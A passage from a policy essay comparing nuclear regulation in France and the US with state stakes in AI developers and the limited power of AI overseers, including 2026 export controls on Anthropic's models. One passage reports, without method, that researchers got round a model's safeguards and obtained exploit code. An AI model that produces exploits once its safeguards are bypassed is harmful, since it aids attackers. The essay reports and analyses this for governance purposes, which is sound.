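The President nominates the NRC's five commissioners and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. By law, the President may remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, which is similar to the protection French law gives ASNR's commissioners.

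On 13 June 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired the Nuclear Regulatory Commission until that January and whose term ran to 2029. Hanson said the President had given no cause and had acted contrary to existing law. The month before, the Supreme Court had let Trump keep two members of other independent agencies out of office while they challenged their dismissals. In December 2025 it heard a Federal Trade Commission case on whether Congress can protect such officials from dismissal at all.

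Trump had also removed members of TVA's board that spring, so within a few months he had dismissed people from both the federal operator and its regulator. There is no sign that he removed Hanson because of TVA. But a commissioner who wanted to shut a federal reactor would now have to consider that the President might dismiss him without a legal reason.

The President had already tightened his control over the NRC's rules. In February 2025 he ordered independent agencies to submit their important regulations to the White House for review. An executive order of 23 May, which dealt only with the NRC, set a limit of eighteen months for deciding on a new reactor and a year for deciding whether an old one could keep operating. It required the NRC to finish rewriting its regulations by 23 November 2026 and to reconsider the assumption that even very small doses of radiation carry some risk. It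 also called for a smaller role for the NRC's committee of outside safety experts and for staff cuts, though the NRC could add people for licensing.

The order aims to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. It calls for the NRC to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. Roussely had proposed a similar balance for France.

There are reasonable arguments for faster licensing. Slow reviews add to the cost of a reactor, and a company that cannot predict when it will get a decision may not build at all. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed with large majorities from both parties, Congress had already told the NRC to work more efficiently. The NRC can also still refuse an application when it has a deadline. But its staff may run short of time on a difficult question, while the White House reviews the agency's rules and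 can dismiss its commissioners. Each of these measures might do limited harm on its own, but together they make it harder for the NRC to tell the government to wait.

The government also has a new financial reason not to wait. On 28 October 2025 it announced an agreement with Westinghouse, the reactor designer, and its Canadian owners, Brookfield and Cameco. The government is to arrange financing for at least $80 billion of new Westinghouse reactors in the United States and help them obtain permits. In return it can receive 20% of the cash that Westinghouse pays out to its owners above a total of $17.5 billion. If the payments reached $30 billion, for example, the government would receive

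20% × ($30 billion − $17.5 billion) = $2.5 billion.

The federal government gets the right to this share only after it has committed to the $80 billion of construction. It could then also require Westinghouse to sell shares to the public by January 2029 if the company looked likely to be worth at least $30 billion. The arrangement is part of a wider policy of taking federal stakes in strategic companies, including chip makers.

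This gives the government an owner's conflict of interest in a part of the industry where the United States had mostly avoided one. The government would have arranged the money for reactors that the NRC has to license and inspect, and a long delay would reduce its income and hurt its prestige. However, it would not control Westinghouse as the French state controls EDF, and its share of the profits is conditional.

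The NRC approved Westinghouse's main design, the AP1000, in 2011, long before this agreement, so the government's interest cannot have affected that decision. The interest could affect later decisions, such as whether a site is suitable, whether a builder may depart from the approved design, or what to do about a faulty component, a problem much like the one ASN faced at Flamanville.

Routine enforcement has continued since Hanson's dismissal. In December 2025 the NRC cited TVA because loudspeakers in the emergency address system at Watts Bar did not work. The agency rated the problem as being of low safety significance, and TVA could fix it without shutting down a reactor.

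## State ownership and funding of AI developers in 2026

Besides its conditional share in Westinghouse, the US government owns 9.9% of the chip maker Intel. By early December 2026 it had not announced a stake in any frontier AI developer, although OpenAI had suggested one and President Trump had said he might take one. Some governments own developers outright, and the Gulf governments come closest to the French state's position as owner of EDF.

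Most ties between governments and AI developers fall well short of ownership. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually starts with small stakes, subsidies, public computing power and government contracts rather than a seizure, and that the nationalisation of AI has therefore already begun. This uses the word too broadly, because a government that only buys a company's software cannot appoint its managers. But each of these ties gives ministers some reason to want a developer to succeed.

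### How governments are tied to AI developers

The French state owns a small part of Mistral, the country's leading AI developer, through its investment bank Bpifrance. The Dutch company ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, became Mistral's largest shareholder in September 2025. Ministers promote Mistral as a French success, but the state cannot choose its managers or collect most of its profits, as it can at EDF. In China, state-owned investors from the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in 2025 in Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. Officials in those cities may want to protect their investment, although the national government makes the main rules on AI.

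India began with subsidies, giving domestic developers public money and access to computing power through its IndiaAI Mission. Kalash cites reports that the government could take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return for this support. The stake would matter mainly for the principle that a state that helps create a valuable model may claim part of its value. The European Union is raising capital for "AI factories" and larger "gigafactories", which are computing centres for training models. A subsidy exposes a government less than a shareholding does because the money is already spent, but a regulator that stopped the company would still embarrass the officials who chose it.

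Government contracts make governments and AI developers depend on each other. Abu Dhabi has signed four agreements with OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*. The emirate's oil company will use OpenAI's models in its operations, and Mubadala, the emirate's sovereign investor, will use AI to analyze investments. So far the government has launched only one pilot, which converts food-import rules into a form that AI systems can read. If the government came to rely on such systems for permits and inspections, an order to withdraw a model would interrupt its own services.

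Abu Dhabi also invests in OpenAI through MGX, an investment company that Mubadala helped to found. MGX took part in OpenAI's funding rounds of March and November 2026, according to Arab48's *بمشاركة "سوفت بنك" و"إم جي إكس"* (2026). It was also one of the first funders of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion plan for American data centres. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that MGX also invested in Anthropic, an OpenAI rival. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, invested $3 billion in Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026. Nairametrics reports that the investment made Humain a significant minority shareholder, and that Humain expected to receive SpaceX shares after xAI and SpaceX merged.

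These foreign holdings give Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi a reason to lobby American officials, but they do not create an owner's conflict in the United States, because neither government enforces American safety rules or can relax an order. The conflict does arise in Saudi Arabia, where Humain also develops its own Arabic-language models and the government both controls the company and writes the rules it must follow.

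Some governments build models themselves. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, makes the Falcon models, and its position resembles that of the CEA in France. In November 2025, US President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order. He directed the Department of Energy to link the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories and use them to train AI models for research in fields such as biotechnology and nuclear energy. The department works with private developers, so Genesis complements companies like OpenAI and Anthropic more than it competes with them. But the government runs it through the same department that acts as both operator and safety regulator at Los Alamos.

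During a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Futurism. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Altman added that a government project did not seem very likely as things stood. If it happened, the government would combine the same roles as the old Atomic Energy Commission.

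Humain and the Technology Innovation Institute resemble EDF and the CEA more than any American developer does, but neither makes the most capable models. The companies that make those models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have mostly private shareholders. None of the developers described here supplies a service whose loss would disrupt a whole country within hours, as the loss of EDF's electricity would disrupt France.

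### The Intel stake

A state can become a shareholder without passing a new law, as the American government did with Intel in August 2025. It acquired 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion, along with warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later. It received no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

Intel had been counting on grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip production, and was not supposed to have to give up shares in return. A shareholder lawsuit has since made some of its board papers public. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, reports that a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The papers also record advice that a refusal would have consequences,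 and that the board should consider the benefits of having a friend in the administration, including help with finding customers. The full notes of the meetings remain sealed at Intel's request, so the public papers do not show what each director thought of this advice.

The investment did very well. The government's shares peaked at $61 billion in value, though a fall in chip stocks had reduced this to about $41 billion by October 2026, according to Mint. By then the government had announced 43 deals for shares or warrants, costing about $30 billion in total. Most were in chips, minerals and quantum computing, and Mint's breakdown lists no frontier AI developer. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said that many officials were making deals but nobody was managing the whole portfolio.

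Before it owned any shares in Intel, the government influenced the company's decision through grants that Intel needed, so the lack of a board seat matters less than it might seem. A developer that needs an export licence, a contract or permission to release a model could come under the same kind of pressure.

### What was proposed, and what was agreed

In June 2026 NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reported that officials had held preliminary talks with large AI companies about the government acquiring some of their shares. The companies would give up the shares voluntarily, and the returns would go to public purposes, perhaps a dividend for every household. Altman had first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025. A person familiar with the matter said Anthropic was not involved in the talks. Trump spoke warmly of the idea that week, telling reporters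 that the public could become "a partner with the companies" (Fortune, 2026).

President Trump's cabinet had not agreed on how to hold the shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, a government programme of investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. Semafor reported that no decision had been made and that executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic.

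In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Altman proposed that every leading American developer contribute the same percentage to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents an annual dividend from the state's oil wealth. OpenAI's 5% would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and said a deal would probably need an act of Congress, because the government had relied on the CHIPS Act to buy its Intel stake.

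Some investors told Axios that the offer was a public relations stunt or a way to win favour with the administration, which was then deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models. The timing makes this plausible, but Altman had suggested a public stake well over a year earlier, so the dispute over releases cannot have been the original reason.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on 18 June that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. According to *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (Mollenkamp, 2026), the tax would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, and the bill was unlikely to become law. Thomson Reuters reported that companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI work within 90 days, so that the public would receive shares in the AI business itself.

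A seven-member commission would manage and vote the shares. The President would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. The sum is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion and the population is about 340 million. But the press release also claims that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but a fund that owned half of each company would bear half of any fall in value, and the payments to households would shrink.

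In an interview that autumn, TIME magazine asked Trump whether the government would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. He answered "I might", according to Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* reports that he firmly rejected nationalising the leading developers in the same interview.

In October, Anthropic announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a "public benefit fund", subject to its shareholders' approval. The fund could receive another 2% each time the company's value rose by half. OpenAI proposed the same percentage, but Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* describes Anthropic's fund as a new entity within the company. The state would own none of these shares, so the fund would give it no new reason to protect Anthropic from a regulator.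 The public would have no say in how the fund spent its money unless Anthropic gave it one.

In late November Trump said he had also considered a stake in Nvidia, whose chips most developers use to train their models. He told the New York Post it was "probably not too late", but had not raised it with the company. Bessent argued that Nvidia did not need government aid, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). The government already has a financial interest in some of Nvidia's sales, because a licensing rule of January 2026 gives the Treasury a share of the proceeds from certain AI chips sold to China, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. The officials who decide whether such a sale threatens national security therefore work for a government that earns money when they approve it.

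None of these discussions had led to a transfer of shares in a frontier developer by early December. The companies' main agreement with the White House, signed in September, was voluntary and covered internal controls and outside auditors.

### What a safety ruling could cost a public shareholder

OpenAI completed the first part of a new funding round in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics. If a public fund owned 5% of the company, its holding would be worth

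5% × $1.25 trillion = $62.5 billion.

Suppose a safety authority then made OpenAI withdraw its best model, and the company lost a tenth of its value. The fund would lose

10% × $62.5 billion = $6.25 billion.

The same hypothetical ruling would cost a larger shareholder proportionately more.

| Public holding | Value at $1.25 trillion | Loss if the company's value falls by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, as OpenAI discussed | $62.5 billion | $6.25 billion |
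| 9.9%, as at Intel | $123.8 billion | $12.4 billion |
| 50%, as Sanders proposed | $625 billion | $62.5 billion |
| 100%, as at EDF | $1,250 billion | $125 billion |

A loss of $6.25 billion would be fairly small, at about $18 for each American. The government's Intel shares lost three times as much value in the autumn of 2026 without any regulator's involvement. The federal government would also lose from a costly ruling even if it owned no shares, because it takes 21% of companies' taxable profits. A 5% stake would entitle it to 5% of the remaining 79%, or about 4% of pre-tax profits. Once OpenAI was profitable, the stake would raise the government's total share from 21% to about 25%. Under the Sanders bill, the total share would rise to about 60%.

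A small stake might still change how politicians behave, because a listed company's share price is public and everyone can see it drop the morning after a safety order. An order's effect on future tax receipts is harder to see, since those receipts come from thousands of companies and have no daily price. According to Primack, Trump regularly mentions Intel's gains. A president who takes credit for an investment will not welcome a decision that reduces its value.

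Altman's plan to include every leading developer would weaken the conflict of interest when a regulator acts against only one of them. If a regulator stopped OpenAI, some of its customers would go to Anthropic or Google, and the fund would recover part of its loss through its shares in those companies. The French state has no such protection at EDF. But those shares would not protect the fund against a rule that slowed all the developers at once, and such rules may matter most for the dangers of advanced AI.

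### The case for public stakes

The simplest argument for public ownership is that the public should share in the profits. Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI depends on humanity's collective knowledge, so the wealth it creates should benefit everyone. If AI also takes many people's jobs, a dividend would replace some of their income.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that he did not expect AI companies to pay normal dividends for a very long time, since many of them spend what they earn. A public fund that promised annual payments would then have to sell shares to make them, so its managers would care about this year's share price. A fund that kept its shares for fifty years would have more reason to favour strict safety rules, because a disaster could destroy most of their value. Whether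 a fund makes early payments or holds its shares could therefore affect safety as much as the size of its stake.

Public ownership might also make AI companies more acceptable. NOTUS cites a poll in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Kalash thinks a small public stake could help by letting the companies show that they were returning some of their gains. It might also cost them less than heavy regulation or a forced break-up. But this could be bad for safety if the companies gave up a stake to avoid rules they ought to face.

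The strongest argument for a large stake is the influence it gives. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and his commission could use its votes to block a dangerous project even where no law forbade it. Unlike a regulator, which normally has to identify a breach or a danger before it can act, a shareholder can vote against a plan without doing so. But the commission could also use its votes to push a company to move faster. The President would nominate the commissioners, and Trump has rejected calls to slow development because he believes the United States has to stay ahead of China.

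### The case against

The main objection is that ownership gives the government a conflict of interest, a concern that Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge raised with NOTUS. Axios noted that even OpenAI's 5% proposal would give the government a vested interest in decisions about whether to limit a model's release. A government with shares might also feel obliged to rescue a failing developer, which would encourage private investors to take larger risks.

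Others worry that politicians would interfere with the companies. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to officials choosing which firms to favour. In a Reuters column, Mike Dolan mentions the risks that state ownership will deter private investors, politicise AI governance and leave taxpayers with losses. The Intel papers give some support to the concern about political interference.

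Kalash proposes several safeguards. A separate fund would hold the shares, and no ministry that regulates or buys AI would control it. The fund would have limited voting rights or none, and any board members would be independent. The companies would stay subject to competition law, liability for harm and safety rules, and could not expect a rescue or special treatment in government contracts.

These safeguards would make it harder for ministers to run a company or direct its models' output. They would do less to reduce the owner's conflict of interest, because non-voting shares lose value just as voting shares do, and the President would still be in charge of the Treasury and most regulators. The government would also give up the influence that Sanders wants it to have. Supporters of public stakes must therefore choose between a passive fund, which can share the profits but cannot restrain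 a company, and an active one, which brings politics into its decisions.

A tax could distribute the gains from AI without the government owning shares in AI firms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested taxing AI firms to fund a basic income, according to *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (Chivers, 2026). Such a tax would still give the government an interest in the industry's growth, especially if millions of households depended on the payments. But it would not give the government a stake in a particular company's share price, and Congress could further reduce its interest in the industry's growth by funding the basic income partly from general taxes.

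## Existing AI overseers and their power over a state-backed developer

If a government acquired a large share of a frontier developer, few existing bodies could stop the developer on safety grounds. The European Commission can take a model off the EU market, but the government institutes in London and Washington that test models cannot block one. Outside auditors, which an Illinois law (SB 315) requires and which several companies promised the White House in September 2026, cannot block one either. Yet in the summer of 2026 the US administration held back models made by Anthropic and OpenAI, using an export control letter in one case and a request in the other.

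The table applies the same five tests to these bodies as to ASN.

| Body | Who chooses its leaders | Who pays | Expertise | Stop power | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU budget | Own staff, plus a panel of independent scientists | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | No general duty to publish its evaluations |
| UK AI Security Institute | The technology department | The same department | Tests models and safeguards before release | None | Chooses what to publish |
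| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The Commerce Department | The same department | Tests models and safeguards before release | None of its own | Chooses what to publish |
| Outside auditors | Normally the developer | Normally the developer | Varies by firm | None | No enforceable duty under the White House accord |

### The European Union's AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which takes the formal decisions. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies the most powerful general-purpose models as carrying "systemic risk" and requires their providers to assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that figure or of learning that it will.

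The Commission can demand documents and then test the model itself or appoint experts to do it. If the tests give it serious grounds for concern, it can request that the provider make the model safer. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. "Request" is a mild word for this, because the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage takes over once turnover passes €500 million, since

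3% × €500 million = €15 million.

A developer with sales of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million. A state research institute with almost no sales could be fined at most €15 million, a very small sum for its government. Under the Act, the Commission could not fine these providers until 2 August 2026, so it has had little time to show how it will use the power.

The Commission has one advantage over a national regulator. Its members may not take instructions from any government, so it could act against a developer owned by the French state without asking a French minister. Its fines generally go into the EU budget. If it fined a French state-owned firm, France would recover less than a fifth of the money through lower contributions to that budget, so the state would lose most of what its firm paid.

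The Commission is less independent of the AI gigafactories it is helping to fund, because its AI Office is part of the department that promotes European AI. A decision against a model trained in one of these gigafactories would embarrass other officials in that department.

### The national-security exclusion

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them.

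The word "exclusively" narrows this exclusion considerably. The Act treats law enforcement and public security as civilian purposes, so it still covers a system that serves both the army and the police. If an army lends a military system to a civilian ministry, the Act applies to the new use. But the government is the first to judge what a system is for, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The Commission would find it hard to challenge a claim about a system it had never seen. France's prime minister has a similar advantage in setting the boundary of a secret nuclear site.

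A model that a government trains for itself and never sells may fall outside the EU's rules on general-purpose models, which apply when a provider places a model on the EU market. A public authority can be a provider, and giving a model away can count as placing it on the market, but a ministry that keeps a model on its own servers for research has not placed it on the market.

A state developer could come under the Act by using its own model. According to the Act's preamble, a developer that puts its own model into service inside its own system counts as having placed the model on the market. It makes an exception for purely internal work that is not essential to a service for others and does not affect people's rights. A government that used its model to decide benefit claims could therefore come under the Commission's supervision, while one that used it to design new materials probably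 would not, however capable the model was.

### Testers and auditors

The UK AI Security Institute has strong technical expertise but no regulatory powers. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also runs the Sovereign AI Unit. The unit has up to £500 million to support British AI companies. If the institute found a danger in a model from one of the supported companies, it would report to a department that had invested in that company. The institute could also test a model the government had trained for itself, but only if ministers agreed.

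CAISI is in much the same position within the US Commerce Department. It tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that no published standard specifies which findings should lead to which restrictions. CAISI's testing can therefore be excellent and still have no consequences, or it can support a restriction that nobody could have predicted.

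An auditor hired by the company it audits is in a weak position, because the company can usually replace it. American financial auditing had this problem for decades. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies, and AI auditors would need a similar body. The Illinois law does at least make audits mandatory, so a developer cannot choose to stop them.

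Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026, but nobody can enforce it in court. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). A signatory that ignored its auditor would risk bad publicity and the President's displeasure. The threat of his displeasure might be serious for a private company, but it gives no protection when the President himself wants a model released.

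### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, after the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

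*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary review system for AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, decides which models the system covers, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can then give the government early access to those models and work with it to choose the first outside users. Because the test is classified, outsiders cannot check whether the NSA applies the same threshold to every company.

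Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. This is narrower than a ban on licensing because the order leaves each department's existing legal powers unchanged, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of partners could use it for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and the UK institute both helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release.

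On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national-security grounds.

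Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). The government did not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains that Commerce can privately tell a company that it now needs an export licence. Commerce has often done this to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese customers, but it had never issued an order this broad.

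The letter, which Bloomberg obtained and published on 16 June, cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology and a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds both a poor fit. The regulation concerns specific countries, while the letter covered all foreign nationals and did not explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible.

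The essay's main objection is that users of Fable receive only answers to their questions, never the model, and the Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a foreign company might ask enough questions to train a copy from the answers, a technique called distillation, which Anthropic has complained about. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later.

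The facts were unclear partly because the government had published no reasons. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the exploit.

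These results suggest that the order did little to reduce the danger Amazon had found, but they come from Anthropic, which wanted its product back. Hoefer also mentions a report, from a single source, that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised this. If that fear was the real reason for the order, Anthropic's tests did not address it.

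Hoefer also points to a more basic disagreement about which models a government should restrict. One approach is to restrict only models that add to what an attacker could already do, which was in effect Anthropic's position. The other is to restrict any model with a dangerous ability, because nobody can recall the ability once it has spread. He thinks both approaches are defensible. Other developers could not tell from the letter to Anthropic which one Commerce had adopted, so they did not know whether their own models were at risk.

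The hold ended in two stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to certain American organisations, about 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

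This time he gave a reason in his letter. Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to some future models, staff to help evaluators and computing power for its research. Some of this built on existing cooperation and may well improve safety. But Anthropic made these promises to the department that was keeping its best products off the market, and no statute limited what the department could ask for.

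Anthropic thought government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. The company was also in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a risk to military supply chains earlier that year. Just Security reports speculation that the administration had singled Anthropic out. There is no direct evidence of this, and the treatment of OpenAI two weeks later counts somewhat against it.

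### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

Altman discussed OpenAI's coming GPT-5.6 model with Lutnick on 24 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, though it faced no order to do so. The company said the government had requested this and that it had told the government who the partners were.

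Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the release. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), drawing on The Information, reports that the administration would approve customers case by case. It attributes the administration's request to concerns at the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. The administration reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to find threats before hostile governments could use the model. It set no known criteria for approving customers.

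The request had no specific legal basis and, strictly speaking, did not need one. OpenAI called its position voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's (Fortune, 2026). But OpenAI had just seen the government remove a rival's models from the market within three days of their release, so it could guess what might happen if it refused. Altman told his staff that the company would prefer a different arrangement in the long term.

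CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source said on 7 July that the administration had approved the launch, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. A White House official denied any such approval, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." A week earlier, however, Lutnick had written on social media that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

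The official was right that the June executive order required no permission, but two of the country's leading developers had waited for the government before releasing a model to the public. The denial also weakened accountability, because an official who has approved nothing does not have to publish reasons or defend them in court.

### Stopping a private firm and stopping the state's own

These cases show that a government can stop a frontier developer quickly when it wants to. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable's release, whereas ASN let Tricastin run for forty days after EDF reported the weak embankment. A government may also know from intelligence about dangers that no independent authority could discover. Speed and access to intelligence are both good reasons to let ministers act in an emergency.

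But the holds cost the government very little. It owned no shares in either company, and Anthropic lost the revenue and dealt with the customer complaints. ASN stopped the reactors at Tricastin even though the French state owned most of the company that lost revenue. If the American government owned half of Anthropic, a similar letter would reduce the value of its own investment.

The events of 2026 are poor evidence that Washington would restrain a national AI project, because the powers it used were discretionary and it could choose not to use them. CAISI's experts might conclude that a government-backed model was too dangerous to release, but they work for the Commerce Secretary. If he disagrees, they cannot issue an order or appeal to anyone who can. An independent body needs a legal right to act without his approval, and leaders whom the President cannot easily dismiss.

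### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created on 4 October 2026, lacks this independence. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the group answers to the President and his chief of staff. It coordinates federal AI policy under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office.

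The group has instructions to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities and recommend what part the federal government should play in oversight. It will also review how agencies learn of AI-related hacks and failures. It could recommend a regulator with real powers, but the announcement gave the group no power to stop a model.

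Clayton did not sound eager to create one. In a CNBC interview on 30 September, he rejected a pause in developing more advanced models and said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harm from AI. He compared the task to the early days of aviation, when "We promoted both aviation and safety at the same time," according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

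The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a duty both to promote air travel and to keep it safe until 1996, when Congress removed the duty to promote it after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people. Clayton's position is more awkward than the FAA's was, because he also oversees intelligence agencies that may use advanced models themselves.

### A model that a federal agency keeps for itself

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission may produce models that no company sells. Export controls would be almost useless for overseeing such a model if only American staff used it, because the technology would never leave the country or reach a foreign national. The White House accord is not legally binding, and only companies signed it. Under the June executive order, developers can voluntarily submit models for review. The Energy Department could ask CAISI or the NSA to test a model, but neither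 agency could require it to do so.

A state such as Illinois could not impose an AI audit on a federal laboratory unless Congress clearly allowed it. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Kentucky could not require federal installations, including TVA power plants, to obtain state air-pollution permits, because Congress had not clearly authorized this. Congress changed the law on air pollution the following year, and it would have to do the same for AI audits.

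A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, known as M-25-21, tells federal agencies to assess the risks of "high-impact" AI and stop using systems that do not meet its requirements. But an agency's own chief AI officer can waive them, and they do not cover national-security systems. If scientists at a national laboratory thought a new model was unsafe, they could complain to the Energy Department's inspector general, who could report to Congress but could not order the laboratory to turn the model off.

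## What the nuclear cases share, where they differ, and what carries over to AI

The table shows how ten disputes over state-run nuclear sites in France and the United States ended.

| Dispute | What the regulator or its staff wanted | Cost to the state | Who prevailed | By which power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor exports, 2010–11 | One safety standard at home and abroad | Possible lost sales | ASN | Public statements, and a statute that only parliament could change |
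| Flamanville vessel, 2015–18 | Proof that the steel was safe, and a new head | About €100 million for the head, and a risk to Areva's rescue | Each in part | Consent before use |
| Carbon checks, 2016 | Checks on five reactors within three months | Lost output before winter | ASN | Order, and consent to restart |
| Tricastin, 2017 | A stop at four reactors | Up to about €250 million in revenue | ASN | Order, and consent to restart |
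| Pipe corrosion, 2021–22 | Inspections across the fleet, and repairs | Twelve reactors off during an energy crisis | ASN, mostly with EDF's agreement | Review of any reactor with known cracks |
| River temperatures, 2022 | The normal limits | About 0.2 terawatt-hours of electricity | Government and EDF | Waiver for public necessity |
| ASN's merger with IRSN, 2023–24 | A year's delay | A slower reform | Government | Ordinary law |
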